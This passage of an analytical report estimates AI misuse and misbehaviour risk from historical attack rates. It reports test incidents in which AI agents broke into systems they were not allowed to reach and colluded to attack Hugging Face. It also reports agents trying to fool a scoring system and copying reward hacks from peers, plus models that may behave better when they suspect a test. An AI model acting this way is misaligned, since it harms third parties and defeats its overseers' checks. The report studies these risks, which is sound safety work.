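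Nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35% by the formula used earlier for software flaws. Forkast reports that AISI ran 122 such tests on seven models and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs, so the other six models took such actions in only one of their 79 runs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, which is far lower than the rates from much smaller collections of records, but the figure means little because many of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to reach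 an outside system.

AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they are more aware of being evaluated. More tests of the same kind can't settle this if newer models recognise those tests. Records of ordinary use would help, as would experiments that change only whether the model believes it is being tested.

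### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known incident also took place in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a target program using one particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into this way. Staff from METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior.

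METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to keep a group of AI agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They soon discovered how to produce correct answers by cheating. However, they wrongly believed that an examiner would read their records and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring system. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

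The share that joined depends heavily on which agents are counted.

| Agents counted | Share that joined |
|---|---|
| All those launched, if there were 20,000 | About 3.5% |
| The 1,200 or so that used the message board | About 58% |
| The 533 already active there for at least four hours | Over 90% |

The first figure includes many agents that never heard of the attack. The last excludes them, but the agents it counts were unusually likely to join. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so even a perfect count would mainly describe that model.

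Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that its task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A few considered telling a human, but none did. The agents still had some limits. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, another rejected the idea as manipulation, and the first agent dropped it. Some human groups have also used some harmful methods but not others, such as those that bombed civilians but avoided chemical weapons.

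The incident gives some support to instrumental convergence, including Omohundro's prediction that systems with quite different goals will seek resources. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model classified 97 as interested in the scoring system and 66 as having a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared computing resources. Many took more access without a clear idea of how the attack would help them.

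His prediction about self-preservation fits less well. Several agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the others. An agent might do this if its goal were the group's success, but not if it were concerned only with its own task. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is little sign that they wanted lasting power.

The evidence about motives is also the least certain part of the investigation. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR's staff found errors in its work and did not have time to check its classification of motives carefully. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what caused its behaviour.

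### How cheating spreads between agents

The Hugging Face incident can't show how much the agents influenced each other, because nobody repeated it with the agents apart. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) made that kind of comparison in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Each was told not to use tricks to get past the test, and to stop and explain if it could not finish. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model.

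| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

An agent that sees a teammate get away with a cheat may take it as permission, or may simply learn a method that works. Vaid found evidence of both. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The record still showed the method, so permission must have mattered. But most agents copied the cheat anyway, which suggests that the working example mattered too.

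Testing agents one at a time can therefore give a misleading rate of cheating. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating when working alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93^16, or about 69%. If the check accepts that cheat and the other agents see it, most of them will probably copy it. Imitation creates the same problem for forecasts of human attacks, but agents can copy each other within minutes.

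Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the check had already accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating therefore does not always spread, though Vaid notes that in another team's experiments an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

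The experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat was more likely to cheat again within the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes.

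A Google DeepMind study found similar behaviour even though researchers had not planted a way to cheat. Import AI (2026) reports that 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematical problems had solved 37 when one found a flaw in the automatic checker. Within 27 minutes, the group had used the flaw to "solve" the other 34. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 14% of the agents broke the rule against cheating.

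About 24% of the DeepMind agents objected, according to tbreak. They checked the false proofs, warned others and filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating. Nothing comparable happened at Hugging Face. The selection effect may explain the difference, because the DeepMind group included honest agents from the start, while most of the agents on OpenAI's message board had probably reached it by looking for ways to cheat.

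### Reporting means, motive and opportunity separately

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (April 2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose that companies report separately on three factors that determine how risky a model is. If a developer published only one overall judgment, readers would not know whether it rested on weak abilities, good behaviour or strong security. The proposal covers models that companies use internally, often before release, and applies the same factors to employees who might misuse or steal a model.

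| Factor | Question about the model | Evidence to report | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Could it cause the harm and hide what it was doing? | Tests of capability and covert reasoning | Skill at breaking into software |
| Motive | Is it inclined to cause harm? | Tests with apparently unwatched chances to misbehave, and records of past misbehaviour | A drive to pass tests, some of them impossible |
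| Opportunity | Could it get the chance to do so undetected? | Permissions, monitoring and security tests | A shared system that let agents communicate |

This is close to Singer's formula, with opportunity as a third factor. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a lack of means to weaken as models improve. Security can fail in unexpected ways, and companies are giving models access to more of their systems. They think the case for safety will depend mostly on motive in the long run, but they still want evidence on all three factors so that a company still has an argument if one assumption fails.

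Motive is the hardest of the three factors to measure. A model that recognises a test may look safer than it is, and Vaid's results show that an agent's tendencies when tested alone may not predict its behaviour in a group. The factors also affect each other. At Hugging Face, the opportunity to communicate gave agents new abilities and exposed them to their peers' example, which gave them a new reason to continue. Evaluators who measured each factor separately could have rated all three as acceptable and missed the danger of the combination.

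Investigations after an incident can fill some of the gaps. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and have the most serious cases investigated to find the "motives" behind them and how training and circumstances produced those motives. Delaney and colleagues would also require a new safety argument when any of the three factors increases, or after a significant unforeseen incident. If most of the old argument no longer held, the company would have 14 days to replace it. California and New York already require large developers to report on the risks of internal use, but their laws let the companies decide most of what the reports contain.

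## Applying the historical rates to AI, with worked estimates

Evidence about a model's means, motive and opportunity describes today's systems. To estimate how often people will misuse later models, or how often those models will misbehave, we have to start from the rates in past cases and judge how much AI changes them.

### From past cases to an estimate

An analyst chooses a reference class, estimates its use rate and the uncertainty in that rate, and then adjusts the links in the chain that AI is likely to change. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), GovAI researcher Righetti took these steps for attacks in which one to five people start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. No such attack is known, so Righetti used a rate of intent from other groups.

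| Reference class | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Past CBRN plotters with science degrees who might have chosen an epidemic | About 0.01 |
| Americans who tried to assassinate their president | About 0.1 |
| People with beliefs that could favour an epidemic, times the share of extremists who turn violent | 0.00002 to 0.01, as a minimum |
| Survey of experts and forecasters, about trained biologists | 1 to 100, as a maximum |

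The estimate depends largely on the reference class. Assuming that epidemic attackers are about as common as presidential assassins gives an estimate ten times as high as one based on past CBRN plots. Righetti gave the survey less weight because some of the answers seemed unreasonably high to him.

The count for a well-chosen class may also be wrong. Public records show about eight American incidents this century involving one well-known toxin, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it, over thirty times the recorded rate of incidents.

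For the last step, Righetti imagined a scenario with no new safeguards, in which AI taught another 10% of science and technology graduates to make a dangerous virus and helped them plan an attack.

| | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Attempts per million a year, biologists with doctorates | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attempts per million a year, science and technology graduates | 0.03 | 0.06 |
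| Attempts per million a year, other people | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Chance that a released virus causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of such an epidemic in a year | 0.15% | About 1% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. His 90% range for the yearly risk with AI help is 0.15% to 13%. Models have improved considerably since he wrote, so his baseline may be out of date.

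### The rule of three

If a reference class contains no attacks, its true rate may still be above zero. Suppose that each of *n* independent cases has the same probability *p* of leading to an attack. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

By the rule of three, no attacks in 300 cases gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the attack rate. For the 50,000 contractors who used Claude without its biological filters, the bound is about 1 in 17,000, if the search would have caught every attempt. The earlier bound from START's data used the same rule, with years as the cases.

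The bound is nearly useless when there are few cases. If an analyst finds five states in a similar position and none of them attacked, the shortcut gives a bound of 60% and the exact formula gives 45%.

Small trials have the same problem even when a few people succeed. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, ten using the company's Beam model and ten using a rival model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant but still concluded that neither model gives novices material help. By the formula used earlier for software flaws, one success in ten is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 40%. The trial also compared the two models only with each other, so it can't show how either compares with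 an ordinary internet search.

The rule also assumes that future cases will be like past ones. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites as some reassurance that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year while biological attacks remain extremely rare. Righetti estimates that the world has about 150,000 biologists with doctorates and laboratory training. If that number stayed the same for the 24 years from 2002 to 2025, and none of them deliberately started an epidemic, that makes 3.6 million person-years without an attack. The upper bound is then about 0.8 attacks per million biologists per year, or at most one attack every eight years on average among 150,000 biologists.

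If AI gave the same ability to 11% of the world's approximately 20 million science and technology graduates, the same bound would allow nearly two attacks a year. This assumes that graduates are no more willing to attack than biologists, which the record of biologists cannot establish. The 3.6 million person-years are also less independent than the rule requires, because the same people are counted year after year and whatever discouraged one of them probably discouraged many others.

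### Ten times as many capable people

The invented example near the start had one million able people and 0.2 successful attacks a year, which gave an 18% annual chance of at least one attack. If AI raises the number of able people to ten million and leaves every other rate unchanged, the expected number of attacks rises to 2 a year. The annual chance of at least one is then 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%, the same as the chance over ten years at the original rate.

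The weak point is the assumption that the nine million newcomers are as willing to attack as the million people who already had the ability. Let *w* be the newcomers' willingness relative to that of the original million. The original million still account for 0.2 attacks a year, and the newcomers add 1.8 × *w*.

| Newcomers' willingness compared with earlier holders (*w*) | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
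|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 18% |
| One-tenth | 0.38 | 32% |
| Half | 1.1 | 67% |
| The same | 2 | 86% |
| Three times | 5.6 | 99.6% |
| Ten times | 18.2 | Almost 100% |

The expected number of attacks varies by a factor of about 90 across the rows, although the number of people able to carry one out is ten million in every row. A test of the AI model could at best establish that ten million figure.

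There are arguments for both ends of the table. Amodei fears that newcomers may be more willing to attack than trained specialists. Righetti assumes the opposite for biological attacks, because biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible and expect a better chance of success. He cites Bruce Ivins, the suspected anthrax mailer, as a specialist who may have carried one out.

Skill changes the result just as much as willingness does. If newcomers are as willing as the original million but succeed only one time in fifty instead of one in five, they add 0.18 attacks a year, and the total is again 0.38. AI could also make the original million more successful. If their success rate doubled, they alone would account for 0.4 attacks a year, more than the 0.38 total when newcomers are a tenth as willing.

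An attack usually has several steps, and AI may help with more than one. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) judges that ESM3, an AI model for biology, could plausibly ease four of the seven steps in a biological attack. The four do not include the first step, forming the intention to attack. The paper cites a 2020 mathematical argument by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson that easing several steps raises the chance of success. If AI doubled the chance of passing each of four steps, the overall chance of success would rise sixteenfold.

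*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that if a physical step remains very hard, even excellent advice on the other steps may leave the overall chance of success low. But it also notes that an attacker who can choose between several routes at one step needs only one of them to work, so a calculation that considers a single route will underestimate the chance of success.

### When capability creates intent

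We learn the most about people's wishes from their restraint when they could easily have attacked. If they held back because an attack was difficult, we learn little about what they would do once it became easy.

Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a certain attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. Alternatively, suppose only one person wants to, with a 1 in 100 chance. The expected rate in both cases is one attack a century, so a historian with fifty years of records showing no attacks could not tell which case was true. If AI then raised each willing person's chance to 1 in 10, the expected rate would be 100 attacks a year in the first case and one every ten years in the second.

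Difficulty also affects how many people keep going. Drawing on several sources, Righetti estimated that of those who put in a month of work on such a weapon, 32% would last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years. If AI cut a year's work to three months, the share who lasted long enough to finish would rise fourfold, from 8% to 32%, even if nobody new wanted to attack.

Some people may also come to want to try because the means are available. Righetti notes that someone who expects a 20% chance of success after three months is more likely to start than someone who expects a 1% chance after a year. His scenario with AI help doubles the assumed rate of trying for everyone except the biologists with doctorates. If those rates had stayed the same, his central figures would give a yearly risk of roughly 0.6% instead of 1%.

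The strength of the effect probably depends on the motive. A reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the number of attacks can soar once an attack becomes very profitable, and that defenders then respond to their losses. This describes cybercrime well, since a cheap new method attracts people who want money and don't much mind how they get it.

Mass murder offers no such profit, and the history of vehicle attacks suggests that ease alone does not create much intent.

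### Which past cases resemble which AI risk

The four bodies of evidence differ in ways that affect how people decide whether to attack.

| | Chemical and biological terrorism | State biological programmes | Software flaws | AI models acting on their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 541 known perpetrators in START's data | About 23 in a century | Many criminals and spies, and tens of thousands of new flaws a year | A few leading models, each running as thousands of copies |
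| Cost of trying | Months of work; about $60 million for Aum Shinrikyo | From $30 million in South Africa to $35 billion in the Soviet Union | Little if an exploit exists, much more to write one | Very little per attempt |
| Fear of punishment | Strong for many people, weak for those ready to die | Retaliation, possibly nuclear | Often weak across borders | Unclear; developers can retrain or withdraw a model |
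| Detection | Police stop many plots, and large attacks are hard to hide | States have hidden programmes for decades | Good for mass attacks, poor for spying | Logs help, but models may behave differently when they suspect a test |
| Size of harm | Usually small, possibly an epidemic | Potentially very large | Usually small, sometimes billions of dollars | Minor cheating to real break-ins so far; the upper limit is unknown |

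The costs are Righetti's figures, and those for states come from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book.

Exploitation rates for software flaws transfer best to AI-assisted hacking, because the attackers are largely the same people with the same motives and there are enough cases to measure a change within months. If AI doubles the supply of flaws, an analyst can start from the share that attackers exploited before and use VulnCheck's 2026 data to check whether it holds. An analyst can't use the rate to estimate how many new criminals AI will attract, because it describes flaws rather than people.

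Terrorism records are the best available starting point for estimates about individuals who might use AI to make biological weapons, mainly because they show how few people have tried. They are much weaker evidence about how often such attempts would succeed, since AI may supply the skills that past plotters lacked. For governments that use AI in weapons research, the record of states is a suitable starting point, since governments will presumably still fear retaliation.

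None of the three human records gives a usable rate for AI models that cause harm on their own, because a model has no career, supporters or capital city to lose. Tests and incidents involving similar models are better evidence. Each new model needs its own rate, because rates can change much faster between models than they did in the human records. In Anthropic's tests, the rate of sandbox breaches fell more than twelvefold between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2.

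### Copies of one model

A thousand copies of an AI model have the same training, so an instruction or situation that leads one copy to misbehave may lead most of the others to do the same. A thousand people who could attack are less alike, since they have different upbringings, friends and worries.

Suppose that 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of causing a certain harm in a year. If they act independently, at least one will almost certainly cause it, and the expected number of incidents is ten. If they all respond in the same way, there is a 99% chance that none does and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number is still ten, but a city can cope much better with ten incidents spread over a year than with a thousand at once.

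Real copies fall between these extremes because they receive different tasks and their answers vary partly by chance. They can also influence each other, as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in did. But shared training also helps defenders, because a developer who finds the fault can correct every copy it runs with one update, which isn't possible with a large group of terrorists.

Correlation also weakens the rule of three. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases that *n* correlated ones are worth is:

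effective number of cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between cases, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If 1,000 test runs show no misbehaviour, the simple rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its rate. With a correlation of only 0.1, the runs provide about as much information as ten independent cases, and the bound rises to roughly 30%. Running the same test another 9,000 times would hardly change this bound, so testers would learn more from a wider variety of situations.

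### Where published models get their numbers

Several published models estimate the number of attackers and attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple email fraud to spying by states. Its baselines come from security companies' reports, police and government data, and news coverage.

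Their count of one type of ransomware gang shows how such a figure is reached. They set out to count gangs of about ten people that break into small and medium-sized companies through software flaws, steal the companies' data and lock their files.

- They estimated that 700 groups carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others, assuming 150 for each of the three largest suppliers and 50 for each of five more.
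- They assumed that about a third were the right size, which they rounded to 200.
- They assumed that 40% of those attacked companies of the right size, which left 80.
- They took from a collection of statistics the figure that 40% use a second form of extortion, which left 32.
- A survey suggested that about 29% of break-ins start with a software flaw, which left about 10.

They estimated 1 to 40 gangs, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year, most likely 200. The central figures give a total of 2,000 attempts a year, and the totals range from 75 using the low ends to 20,000 using the high ends.

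To estimate what AI would change, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and gave new estimates. This procedure is a form of the Delphi method.

The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently having ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was assumed to be.

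The nine experts worked on only one of the nine attacks. For the others, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human specialist checked the results for implausible values. On the one attack both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other, but that may not mean they were more reliable, since five characters played by one model are no more independent than copies of it.

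The team could multiply a baseline for ransomware because ransomware already exists. They point out that an untried type of attack has a baseline of zero attackers and zero attempts, which stays zero when multiplied by any amount of AI help.

This problem arises directly in models of biological attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* includes a term for attacks per year but gives it no value for biology. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) uses the 30 mass murders recorded in 2017, which in effect assumes that every mass murderer would choose a biological weapon. Righetti's baseline rates, applied to everyone in his three groups regardless of ability, imply between two and three attempts a year worldwide. The MOCET figure is more than ten times higher, even before accounting for AI capabilities.

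### Are such numbers falsely precise?

Righetti's figure of 1.05% a year is a product of several rough judgments, not a measurement. Experts at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues warned that adding detail to a model can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Nobody can test a forecast of catastrophe against a series of past catastrophes. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports a similar concern among experts on AI and biology, who said that variable data and the role of tacit knowledge make credible baselines hard to set.

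The errors in the links may also be correlated. Suppose each of four estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they tend to offset each other and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about nine, compared with 81 if they all go the same way. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat their inputs as independent without good reason, and that a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related.

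These are strong objections to quoting a single figure, and the modellers mostly accept them. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, such as powers of ten, because there is too little history to support precise probabilities. Righetti had six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records review his work. Their median estimate of the yearly risk with AI help was 0.6%, compared with his 1%. This is somewhat reassuring, but they were responding to his model, so their estimates could easily share its mistakes.

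The objections are less convincing as reasons to avoid numbers altogether. A company that adds a safeguard because a model gives "significant" help has also made a judgment about attackers, but nobody can see it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls for quantitative thresholds so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. Separate numbers also let critics dispute a particular link. Someone who thinks Righetti's rate for graduates is ten times too high can change it and see how much the result moves.

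A very uncertain estimate can still be enough to make a decision. Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths with AI help is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, and he treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion. At the bottom of the range, a safeguard that halved the risk would prevent 600 expected deaths a year, worth about $5 billion. It would therefore be worthwhile anywhere in the range if it cost $1 billion a year. At $50 billion a year, the decision would depend on how many people would try, which better tests of the AI model would not measure.
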